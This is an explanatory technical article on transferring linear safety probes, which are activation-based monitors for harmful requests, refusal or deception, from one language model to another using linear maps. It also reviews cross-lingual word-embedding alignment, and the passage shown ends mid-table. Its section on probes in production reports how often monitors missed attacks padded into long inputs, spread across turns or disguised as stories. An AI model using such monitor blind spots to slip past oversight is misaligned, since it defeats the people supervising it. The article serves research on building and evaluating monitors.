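# When a Safety Probe Trained on One Language Model Can Be Carried to Another

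## What a safety probe reads and why it is tied to one model

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model and returns a score for a safety-related property, such as whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, or whether the model is deceiving the user. Developers run probes alongside the model as monitors that need little computation. A probe works on the internal numbers of one particular model. Another model, even one of the same size with similar abilities, arranges its numbers differently, so anyone who wants to use the probe there has to translate between the two arrangements. Researchers have tested such translations almost entirely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to about 70 billion parameters.

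### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it, so a token's vector after any layer is the sum of its starting vector and all the updates so far. This sum is called the activation, or hidden state, at that layer and token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 entries. The updates also draw on earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can contain a good deal of information about the whole prompt.

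A linear probe holds one weight for each entry of the activation. It multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the products and adds a fixed offset:

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the offset. Take a toy model whose activations have three entries, and a probe for harmful requests with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and offset −1. Someone asks how to get into a stranger's house without a key, and the activation is (1.2, 0.4, 1.0). The score is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Someone else asks how to oil a stiff lock, with activation (0.3, 0.9, 0.8), and the score is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.9. With the alarm set at zero, the probe flags the burglar and lets the householder through.

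To find the weights, a developer collects examples with and without the property, records the model's activations on them and fits a classifier. The simplest choice of weights is the mean difference, which is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. For the two prompts above, it is (0.9, −0.5, 0.2). The mean difference ignores how widely activations scatter within each group. If an entry varies for reasons unrelated to harm, the mean difference may still give it a large weight, whereas a better probe gives it less. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three open models, using true and false answers to questions and positive and negative reviews. A probe that corrected for the scatter scored a random positive example higher than a random negative one 96–98%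 of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain mean difference.

The mean difference is most useful for steering, where a researcher adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. In the same three models, with the disturbance to unrelated text held equal, the best probe for truthfulness shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did better than either. The direction that best detects a property therefore need not be the one that best changes it, and the two also need different rules when someone carries them to another model.

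### Probes in use

Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which was done on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's probes take each token's activations from a layer in the middle of the model and combine them into a single score for the prompt. If the score passes a threshold, the system can step in.

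The probe's accuracy depended heavily on how it combined the tokens. A linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks buried in very long inputs padded with code, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. The team's preferred probe, a small neural network that averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, missed 3% of these attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories. All these errors occurred on the model the probes were trained on.

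Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only added work is the probe's own small calculation. On an error measure that weighted false alarms heavily, the preferred probe scored 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as the classifier, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error fell below that of either alone, though the error bars are wide. Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes did about as well at spotting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) matched medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth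 of the computation.

Running a probe takes little compute, but building one takes more work. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled short attack prompts and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and set the thresholds on separate data. Training directly on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold. The resulting probe is tied to the activations of one model, and developers often replace or fine-tune their models, which can leave an old probe misaligned. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, give another reason to transfer probes. An organisation may want to monitor a private model on private data that it cannot share, using a probe that someone else developed on a model and data open to both. In all these cases, a probe that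 worked on the new model would save most of the labelling, though someone would still have to test whether it worked.

### Measuring how well a probe separates

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so the percentages quoted above from Sadeghi and Becker are AUROCs. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect ranking, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, even though the shift could make an alarm with a fixed threshold go off for every example.

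AUROC has another weakness, which matters whenever someone compares two good probes. Suppose that the scores of each class follow a bell curve, with the same spread for both. The class separation, written d', is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. Draw one positive and one negative score at random and subtract: the result again follows a bell curve, with average d' and spread √2 in the same units. The chance that it comes out above zero is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is the AUROC, and turning the formula round gives

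d' = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

| Class separation d' | AUROC | Positives caught when 1% of negatives raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

The first unit of separation (d') raises AUROC by 0.26, and the fourth raises it by only about 0.015. The fourth unit still matters to someone running a monitor, because it raises the share of attacks caught from 75% to 95%. A probe whose separation falls from 4 to 3 when it is moved to another model therefore loses a quarter of its separation but keeps 97% of its above-chance AUROC. Real results show the same pattern. The truthfulness and sentiment probes that Sadeghi and Becker carried between models kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, but only 65–79% of its d'. Real scores rarely follow two bell curves of equal width, so a d' calculated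 from AUROC is best treated as AUROC on a stretched scale, though it still reflects losses near the top better than AUROC does.

### Why a probe cannot simply be copied

Some obstacles are simple differences in size. Activations in Qwen2.5-3B have 2,048 entries and those in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096, so a probe for one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Of the three models that Sadeghi and Becker used, two have 32 layers and Gemma-3-12B has 48, and there is no set rule for matching layers between them. At the layers they studied, the typical length of an activation vector was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so an offset tuned for one would be meaningless in another.

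Even if all of that matched, the copied probe could still fail. A second model could compute exactly the same things as the toy model but store the first two entries in the opposite order. The question about the stranger's house would then give (0.4, 1.2, 1.0), which the copied probe scores as 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.9. The question about the stiff lock would give (0.9, 0.3, 0.8) and a score of 0.9. The probe would flag the householder's question and miss the burglar's, although the second model has all the same information as the first. Swapping the probe's first two weights as well would restore the original scores.

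Real models differ by more than a swap of two entries. Each part of a model takes in the activation through one weight matrix and adds its output back through another. If every activation is rotated and those matrices are adjusted to undo the rotation, the model gives the same output for every input. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) credits this observation to earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. Training rewards a model for its outputs, so little in training pushes two models that start from different random weights toward the same coordinates.

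McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a very small open model, that differ only in the random seed used in training. The rotation that best aligned one copy with another was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. McCann also took steering directions from one copy and added them unchanged to the others. They disturbed the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original copy's, but this larger effect was a misfire rather than stronger steering.

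The coordinates are only partly arbitrary. Some steps inside a model act on each entry separately, as does Adam, the standard training algorithm, and this can pull features towards particular axes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 12 models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each entry of one model's activations with the most correlated entry of another's over 627 sentences, then repeated the matching after randomly rotating one model's axes. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The gap appeared in every pair of models, so it is probably real, but it is much too small to make copying work.

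Bakker and Louizos copied probes directly between larger models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe from one can be applied to the other without adjustment. On multiple-choice trivia, the copied probes averaged an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes used on their original models. On a safety task, the copied probes averaged 0.50. Individual scores varied widely, and one trivia probe scored 0.20 on its new model, which means its outputs were largely backwards, like the toy probe's after the swap.

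### Facts about the text and facts about the model

Translating between two models' coordinates addresses only part of the problem, because the label that a probe predicts may also change from model to model. A request for a working attack on a database is harmful whichever model receives it, so one set of labelled prompts can test a harmfulness probe on any number of models. But if a probe predicts whether a model is about to refuse, err or deceive, the correct label for the same prompt may differ between models.

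Models differ considerably in how often they give unsafe answers and in which questions they can answer correctly. Bakker and Louizos gave six models the same prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions, and used a separate model to grade the answers. It classified 12.2% of Mistral-7B's answers as unsafe, compared with 2.0–6.6% for the other five. Sadeghi and Becker gave three models six tries at each of 4,000 factual questions and labelled a question "unknown" to a model if none of its tries was right. The models' labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56–0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

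For facts about the model, checking a carried probe requires fresh labels from the target model's own behaviour, which reduces the saving. It is also uncertain what the carried probe would detect. If the translation reproduced exactly what the source model would have computed on the same text, the probe would detect what the source does not know, even if the target knows it. A looser translation, which matches the general state of not knowing in one model with the same state in the other, would let the probe detect what the target does not know. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes for "unknown" kept most of their accuracy when scored against the target's own labels, which suggests that the translation was of the looser kind, at least for that property and those three models.

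## How a linear map carries a probe into another model

To use a probe from a source model A on a target model B, a developer has to convert B's activations into those A would have computed on the same text. Developers usually do this with a linear map, which is a matrix plus an offset. Fitting the map takes a few hundred to several thousand texts, which don't need labels.

### From paired texts to a carried probe

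The developer first picks a layer in each model. Sadeghi and Becker used the layer 44% of the way through each of their three models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) picked a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer whose activations correlated most strongly with those of the first.

Next, the developer runs the same texts through both models and records a pair of activations for each text, one from each model. Both activations have to represent the same stretch of text, but models split text into tokens differently. Sadeghi and Becker therefore cut their texts only at word boundaries and recorded the activation at the last token, which fell on the same word in every model. The texts were Wikipedia sentences, chosen without regard to truthfulness, sentiment or anything else the probes detect. The researchers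 fitted each map on 12,800 sentences and used another 3,200 for tuning and checking.

The developer then fits a map to the pairs and uses it to convert the probe's weights. The result is an ordinary probe for B, which runs without A.

### Three ways to fit the map

Put B's activations in a table X, one row per text, after subtracting B's average activation. Do the same for A in a table Y. The aim is a matrix M and an offset b such that h_A ≈ M h_B + b. Ridge regression picks the M with the smallest total squared error plus a penalty, which is α times the sum of M's squared entries. The solution is

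Mᵀ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix, and b is A's average activation minus M times B's average.

The penalty is needed because M has so many entries. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) describes maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries, about 4.2 million numbers, fitted to 128 texts without a penalty. When there are fewer texts than entries in an activation, infinitely many maps can fit the texts exactly, and many of them would fail on new text. The penalty selects one map with small entries.

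Ridge also hurts any probe that depends on an axis along which B's activations vary little, because it in effect treats such axes as noise. Let s² be the sum of squares of B's activations along one of their principal axes. Ridge multiplies the unpenalised estimate for that axis by s²/(s² + α), so the axis keeps 99% of its estimate when s² is a hundred times α, but 9% when s² is a tenth of α.

A Procrustes map can only rotate and reflect. It comes from the singular value decomposition of the table that records how A's entries vary with B's:

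YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, and the map from B to A is Q = UVᵀ

The decomposition pairs directions in B (the columns of V) with directions in A (the columns of U), and Σ lists how strongly the two directions in each pair vary together. Leaving out Σ preserves lengths and angles when directions in B are mapped to their partners in A, but it also gives a pair matched by chance the same weight as a pair that varies together strongly. If one model is wider than the other, the number of pairs equals the width of the narrower model, and the map ignores the rest of the wider space.

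In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by restricting the map to a rotation, using steering directions for single words. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted maps on 6,000 words, carried the directions of 300 other words between models of different families, and added them to the target's activations. They then checked whether this changed the probabilities of about 2,500 further words in the same pattern as the target's own direction did. In the middle layers, the rank correlation was 0.78 with a rotation, 0.85 with ridge regression, and 0.84 with a rotation when they evened out the variance of the source's axes beforehand and restored the target's variances afterwards. For these directions, then, the models differ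 mostly by a rotation, and nearly all of the remaining difference is stretching along axes.

The last method compresses both models' activations before fitting a map between them. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used it to carry steering directions from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to larger siblings, the largest with 70 billion. They kept only the 256 principal components of each model, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. They then fitted a ridge regression between the two sets of components and expanded the result back to full width. The fitted part has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 34 million for a full map from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B, so 1,024 harmless texts were enough to fit it.

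This works only if the direction of interest lies largely within the main components. In the three source models, the kept components held 24%, 42% and 59% of the squared length of the direction that Bonás and colleagues wanted to carry, and the map dropped the rest. The carried directions still changed the larger models' behaviour, but a probe may not work as well after such a loss. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, demonstrated this risk with artificial data in which two spaces shared eight underlying quantities. As they added up to 56 dimensions of unrelated variation, that variation took over the main components, and the accuracy of probes carried through them fell from 99.6% to 57%, where 50% is chance. Probes carried by a map between the full spaces stayed at 99%.

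### The probe rule and the steering rule

Once the developer has a map from B to A, the carried probe follows from one substitution. Leave aside the probe's own offset, which does not change, and put the map into the score:

w·h_A ≈ w·(M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b

The weights for B are therefore Mᵀw. The probe rule is that the transpose of the target-to-source map converts a probe's weights into weights for the target model. The term w·b adds the same amount to every score, so it matters only for an alarm with a fixed threshold.

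A steering direction is a displacement, and it needs the map in the other direction, h_B ≈ N h_A + c. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the corresponding activation in B moves by

N(h_A + δ) + c − (N h_A + c) = Nδ

Under the steering rule, the source-to-target map itself carries a steering direction into the target model, and the offset cancels. Chen and colleagues found the same two rules when they carried over sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into thousands of features and then rebuild it. The weights that detect features follow the probe rule, and the weights that rebuild the activation follow the steering rule.

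The probe rule and the steering rule can give very different vectors. If B stores the same two quantities as A, but with the first multiplied by 4 and the second divided by 4, then h_B = S h_A with S = diag(4, 0.25). The map from B back to A is S⁻¹ = diag(0.25, 4), so the probe rule turns A's probe w_A = (1, 1) into (0.25, 4). The new first weight is a quarter of the old one, which cancels the fourfold increase in B's first entry. Applying the steering rule to the probe by mistake gives (4, 0.25), which multiplies the first entry by 4 a second time. The cosine between the two vectors is 2/16.06, or about 0.12, so they are almost at right angles.

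| Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B, probe rule | Score in B, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | (8, −0.25) | 1 | 31.9 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (4, −0.5) | −1 | 15.9 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | (−4, 0.5) | 1 | −15.9 |

With the alarm threshold at zero, the wrongly carried probe misclassifies both of the last two texts. The opposite mistake, carrying a steering vector as if it were a probe, is just as harmful. To reproduce in B a push of (1, 1) in A, one must add (4, 0.25). Adding (0.25, 4) instead is equivalent to a push of about (0.06, 16) in A, which is almost entirely along the second axis.

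If B is only a rotated copy of A, the choice of rule makes no difference, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose and the transpose of the inverse is therefore the rotation itself. The same holds for reflections, such as the swap of two entries that disabled the toy probe earlier. A uniform change of scale alters the length of the carried vector but not its direction. The rules give different directions only when the map stretches some directions more than others. Real models have enough of this uneven stretching to matter, since every probe that Sadeghi and Becker carried into Gemma-3-12B by the steering rule performed close to chance.

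Carrying probes in both directions between two models takes two maps, because inverting one does not give the other. A map between models of different widths has no inverse, and even at equal widths, regression maps fitted in opposite directions do not undo each other. For example, suppose both models record the same quantity on the same scale, and the two records have a correlation of 0.5. The best prediction of B from A then has a slope of 0.5, and so does the best prediction of A from B, whereas inverting the first map would give a slope of 2. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted each direction separately. Chen and colleagues trained both maps together, with a penalty whenever a round trip failed to return to its starting point. Going from a small model to a larger sibling and back raised the small model's prediction error by less than 1%, while going from the larger model to the small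 one and back raised the larger model's error by 1.4–13%. A linear map from a small model also reaches only a subspace of the larger one, with no more dimensions than the small model has, so a carried probe cannot use information the larger model stores outside that subspace.

For ridge maps, the probe rule can also be read another way. Multiplying the ridge solution by w gives

Mᵀw = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀ(Yw)

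Here Yw is the list of scores that A's probe gives to the fitting texts, up to a constant. The right-hand side is therefore an ordinary ridge regression that predicts those scores from B's activations. Carrying a probe amounts to training a new one on B, using the old probe's scores as labels, so the choice of texts matters. Few Wikipedia sentences are harmful, for example, so a harmfulness score will vary across them mostly for other reasons, and the regression may learn that variation instead of harmfulness.

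### Why the overall fit can mislead

The standard measure of a map's quality is R², the share of the variance in A's activations that the map predicts. R² covers all directions, but a probe's score depends only on the direction w. If e is the map's error on some text, the carried score is off by w·e, so errors at right angles to w have no effect.

Suppose that A's activations have two axes, with variances of 99 and 1, and that a map predicts the first axis perfectly but always gives the average for the second. The map explains 99% of the variance, so its R² is 0.99. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads only the second axis, so its carried weights are (0, 0), every text gets the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5. A map that captures only the second axis has an R² of 0.01 but carries this probe perfectly.

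Something close to the second case happens with real models. The maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted on Wikipedia sentences explained 48–70% of the variance on new sentences of the same kind, but only 13–47% on the question-and-answer texts and reviews used to test the probes. The map that carried Llama's truthfulness probe into Gemma explained only 15% of the variance on the truthfulness texts, yet the carried probe kept 89% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe.

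A probe can also tolerate a fair amount of error along its own direction. Suppose the map's errors add random scatter to the scores, as large as the scatter already present within each class. The variance doubles, so the class separation d' shrinks by a factor of √2. If d' was 4, it falls to 2.8, and the AUROC drops only from 0.998 to 0.977. Errors that depend on the class are more dangerous, for example if the map shifts the scores of harmful texts slightly toward the harmless class.

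Because most directions don't affect a probe's output, Lee and Kondor aligned only the directions that affect at least one probe in a set of source probes. In their artificial data, this restricted map and a full map both reached 99% accuracy for properties that the set covered. For a property outside the set, the full map still reached 99%, while the restricted map fell to chance. The restriction therefore doesn't improve any carried probe, but it lets someone compute, without any labels from the target, how much of a new probe's direction the set covers.

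### Properties that no linear probe can read

Even a perfect linear map can't let B's probe detect a property that A's probe couldn't, and there are some properties that no linear probe can detect. Suppose a model records two facts, each as +1 or −1, and the property is present when the two agree. The positive cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average to (0, 0). The negative cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also average to (0, 0). The mean difference is therefore zero, and no other choice of weights and threshold separates the classes. The product of the two entries does separate them, because it is +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones. In Lee and Kondor's test of this case, a linear probe scored 50% and a quadratic probe, which can use such products, scored 100%.

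A safety monitor may need to detect a property of this kind. Lee and Kondor gave the example of a mismatch between request and response, where a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They fed the scores of two linear probes, one for the risk of the prompt and one for refusal in the response, into a classifier. The AUROC was 0.91 with a linear classifier and 0.97 with a quadratic one.

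Quadratic probes can be carried too, because a linear change of coordinates turns one quadratic formula into another. In 20 random changes of coordinates, Lee and Kondor's converted quadratic probes reproduced the original scores almost exactly. A probe restricted to the same 50 terms in the new coordinates failed completely. A probe limited to a few entries or terms depends on one model's axes, because a map generally spreads those few weights over many entries.

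### Why raw weights cannot be compared across models

A near-zero cosine between two models' probe weights, compared without a map, does not show that each model has its own detection direction. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, drew that conclusion from probes for harmful output in models from four families (Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma), where every pair had an absolute cosine below 0.02. Mitra has since reported errors in the evaluation code that leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

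If two models are identical except for a quarter turn of their first two axes, the probe (1, 0) in one becomes (0, 1) in the other. The cosine between the two probes is 0, although they give every text the same score. Other rotations could produce any other cosine without changing the scores. Chance would also give a cosine near zero, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size.

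Comparing directions makes more sense when one model was fine-tuned or distilled from the other, because the successor starts from its parent's weights and so inherits its coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measures the angle between the parent's and successor's safety directions on the same prompts and at the same layer, after dividing both models' activations by the parent's standard deviations.

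Directions from unrelated models can be compared only after one is carried into the other model, and their cosine still needs a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker carried mean differences between their models, then did the same with shuffled labels. For some pairs, the top 5% of cosines from shuffled labels began as high as 0.66, so a cosine of 0.6 is not always evidence of a match. A direction with a low cosine can still steer the model: two sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, yet steered it about 70% as strongly.

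### Near-isomorphism

All of this assumes near-isomorphism, meaning that a single linear map takes nearly every item in one space close to its counterpart in the other. A probe can still work in the other model without this condition, as the example with an R² of 0.01 showed, but most probes should carry over when it holds.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a linear map to carry a probe from one model to another. Lee and Kondor proved that if two models give identical output scores for every input, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and perhaps an offset, provided the activations and the output weights use all the available dimensions. If the outputs agree approximately, the activations also agree approximately after a suitable map. However, models from different families do not give identical outputs, and developers often place probes in the middle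 layers, which the theorem does not cover.

Murphy and Brostow considered which changes of coordinates leave a single model's outputs unchanged. Each part of a modern language model rescales an activation to a standard length before using it. Uneven stretching would interfere with that step, so only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve the outputs. This limits how one model could be rewritten, but doesn't explain why two separately trained models should differ by a rotation. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models of the same world learn the same relations among concepts, and leave testing this to future work.

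Researchers therefore need to measure near-isomorphism for each pair of models. One way is a retrieval test, which maps a text's activation into the other model and checks whether the nearest activation there belongs to the same text. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* reports this test for all 20 ordered pairs of five models. With 32 candidate texts, the nearest activation belonged to the right one 70–97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The best result came from a pair that included Mamba, which is not a transformer, even though a comparison of nearest neighbours before mapping had ranked Mamba as the least compatible of the five. But choosing among 32 texts is fairly easy, and a map that passes this test may still blur the distinction that a particular probe needs.

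## When a linear map between languages worked

Since 2013, translation researchers have run a harder version of the test of picking the right text out of 32. They map a word's vector from one language's space into another's and look for its translation there, often among more than 100,000 candidates. Their work is the longest record of when a single linear map can connect two separately trained spaces.

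### Translating words by mapping their vectors

A word embedding is a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, that represents one word. Unlike an activation, it is the same wherever the word occurs. A small neural network learns the embeddings from a large body of text by predicting either a word's neighbours from the word or the word from its neighbours. "School" and "university" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors end up close together.

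Each language's embeddings are learned from its own text, so the axes of two languages have no fixed relation. However, in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) rotated plots of English and Spanish embeddings by hand and noticed that the words for numbers and animals formed similar patterns in both. They attributed this to all languages describing the same world, in which a cat is smaller than a dog.

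The seed dictionary paired the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language with their translations from Google Translate. A linear map W was fitted to these pairs by least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. The predicted translation of a new word was the target word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the new word's mapped vector. Precision at 1 is the share of test words for which this prediction is correct.

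On the next 1,000 most frequent words, the map's top-ranked word matched the listed translation 33% of the time from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Matching words by spelling got 13% and 5%, and comparing raw counts of neighbouring words got 19% and 9%. The scores somewhat understate the method's accuracy, because a synonym of the listed translation counts as an error. With billions of words of news text instead of the original few hundred million, the Spanish figure rose to 53%.

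Mikolov and colleagues also found a way to tell which translations to trust. If a mapped vector lands far from every word in the target language, the translation is probably wrong. When they kept only words whose mapped vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the nearest target word, they still translated 54% of the test words, and precision at 1 rose from 53% to 71%. This check needs no dictionary beyond the one used to fit the map.

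### Rotations and free maps

The map in this first experiment could stretch and skew the space. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, argued that this was inconsistent, because the fit minimised distances while the search for translations compared angles. They scaled every word vector to length 1 during training and restricted the map to a rotation or reflection, which kept the mapped vectors at length 1. They took 6,000 frequent English words and their Spanish translations, fitted both kinds of map on nine-tenths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

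| Entries per vector (English / Spanish) | Free map, original vectors | Rotation, normalised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 / 300 | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| 500 / 500 | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| 700 / 700 | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 800 / 200 | 35.4% | 40.1% |

The free map's decline as the vectors gained dimensions looks like overfitting. A free map between spaces of 700 dimensions has 490,000 entries to fit, and Xing and colleagues had only 5,400 word pairs to fit them on. A rotation has about half as many free parameters, because it must preserve all lengths and angles. But the parameter count can't be the whole explanation. The rotation at 700 dimensions found a third more translations than the free map at 300, even though it had slightly fewer training numbers per free parameter (about 15, compared with 18). Another difference is that a free map can stretch vectors and a rotation can't. The free map can use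 very large entries to fit chance patterns along an axis where the training vectors vary little, and those entries can then send new words far from their translations.

Xing and colleagues changed the vectors and the map together, so their table can't show how much each change contributed. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2016) tested the changes separately in *Learning principled bilingual mappings of word embeddings while preserving monolingual invariance*, using English and Italian vectors of 300 entries and a dictionary of 5,000 pairs. On unmodified vectors, the free map scored 34.9% and the rotation 36.7%. Normalising lengths alone made little difference. Also subtracting each language's average vector raised the free map to 38.5% and the rotation to 39.3%. The rotation was better each time, but by much less than the nine points that Xing and colleagues found with vectors of the same size.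 Something else in their set-up, perhaps the normalisation during training, probably accounts for part of their gain.

The 2016 comparison also measured how much mapping damaged the vectors of the source language, English, using analogy questions such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". Accuracy was 76.7% before mapping, 73.8% after the free map and still 76.7% after the rotation. The rotation couldn't have changed accuracy because it preserves angles and lengths, and the answers depend only on those.

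Rotations had their largest advantage over free maps when the dictionary was poor. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, built a dictionary without a translator by pairing words spelled the same in English and Italian, such as "London" and "DNA". Some of these pairs are false friends or noise. A free map fitted on them found 1% of translations into Italian and 3% into English, while their rotation-based method found 40% and 34%. That method also used a better rule for choosing neighbours and dropped the weakest directions. With a proper dictionary, these two additions raised accuracy into Italian by only six points, so most of the gap probably came from the rotation.

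Smith and colleagues also offered a proof that the map, W, should be a rotation. A pair of words gets the same similarity score whichever language is mapped into the other only if the return map is Wᵀ. If a round trip must also bring every word back to where it started, then WᵀW must be the identity matrix, which makes W a rotation or reflection. This second requirement assumes that the two spaces already have almost the same shape, so the proof shows what form a consistent map would take, but not whether a good one exists for a given pair of languages.

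### Finding the map without a dictionary

If two spaces are rotated copies of each other, their shapes alone should be enough to align them. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, tried this with 300-entry embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to tell mapped source words from real target words. At the same time, they adjusted the map, keeping it close to a rotation, to make the discriminator fail. Once the two clouds of words roughly overlapped, they used pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a dictionary and fitted a Procrustes map to it.

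They also dealt with hubs, which are vectors that turn up as the nearest neighbour of a great many others. Their corrected score for a mapped word x and a candidate y is

2·cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r, so its score falls. With a rotation fitted on a dictionary, this correction raised precision at 1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for English to Spanish, and from 68.4% to 73.5% for English to German. The map itself was the same before and after, so a low retrieval score can partly reflect how one searches for neighbours.

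The table gives precision at 1 from English, with 200,000 candidate words and the hub correction in both columns.

| Target language | Rotation fitted on a 5,000-word dictionary | Rotation found without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 28.2% |

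The method did as well as the dictionary-based map for Spanish, French and German. It scored 8 points lower than that map for Russian and 10 points lower for Chinese, two languages where the dictionary-based map was also much weaker. Conneau and colleagues attributed the low Esperanto scores to a test dictionary that ignores words' multiple meanings.

This kind of training was unstable outside favourable conditions. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) replaced the discriminator with a direct comparison of the two languages' shapes. If Italian were an exact rotation of English, "two" would have the same similarities to all other English words as "due" has to all other Italian words, but they would be listed in a different order. The researchers therefore sorted each word's list of similarities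 and paired the words whose sorted lists matched best.

Only about 0.5% of the resulting English–Italian pairs were correct, but that was enough to start from. The method then alternated between fitting a rotation to the current dictionary and using that rotation to build a better dictionary. To keep it from settling on a bad solution, the researchers randomly ignored most candidate pairs at first and included more whenever progress stalled. They also used only the 20,000 most frequent words in each language.

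The method worked in all ten runs for each of four languages. From English, it averaged 48.1% for Italian, 48.2% for German, 37.3% for Spanish and 32.6% for Finnish. It beat every earlier method, including those that used a 5,000-word dictionary, in every language except Finnish, where it came within 0.3 points of the best.

After the alternation had settled, the researchers went beyond rotation and stretched the axes according to how strongly the two languages agreed along them, which added between 0.8 and 2.5 points. In their comparison of earlier methods, a regression by Shigeto and others, with no rotation constraint, scored 41.5% for Italian and 43.1% for German, while a rotation on normalised and centred vectors scored 39.3% and 41.9%. So a rotation is a reliable way to find a match from weak evidence, but once the match is good, some stretching can improve it. The middle-layer word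 directions that Murphy and Brostow carried between language models showed the same pattern.

### The same test on language models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the activations of language models each trained on a single language. They used nine models from the Goldfish family, each with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, for English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The models share a design but no vocabulary or training text, and samples of the non-English training text contained at most 0.1% English lines.

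For each pair of languages, the researchers collected about 5,000 translated sentences and represented each sentence by an average of its token activations, with more weight on later tokens. They fitted maps on 80% of the sentences and tested retrieval on the rest. The figures are for the final layer, averaged over all 36 language pairs.

| Map | Right sentence found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
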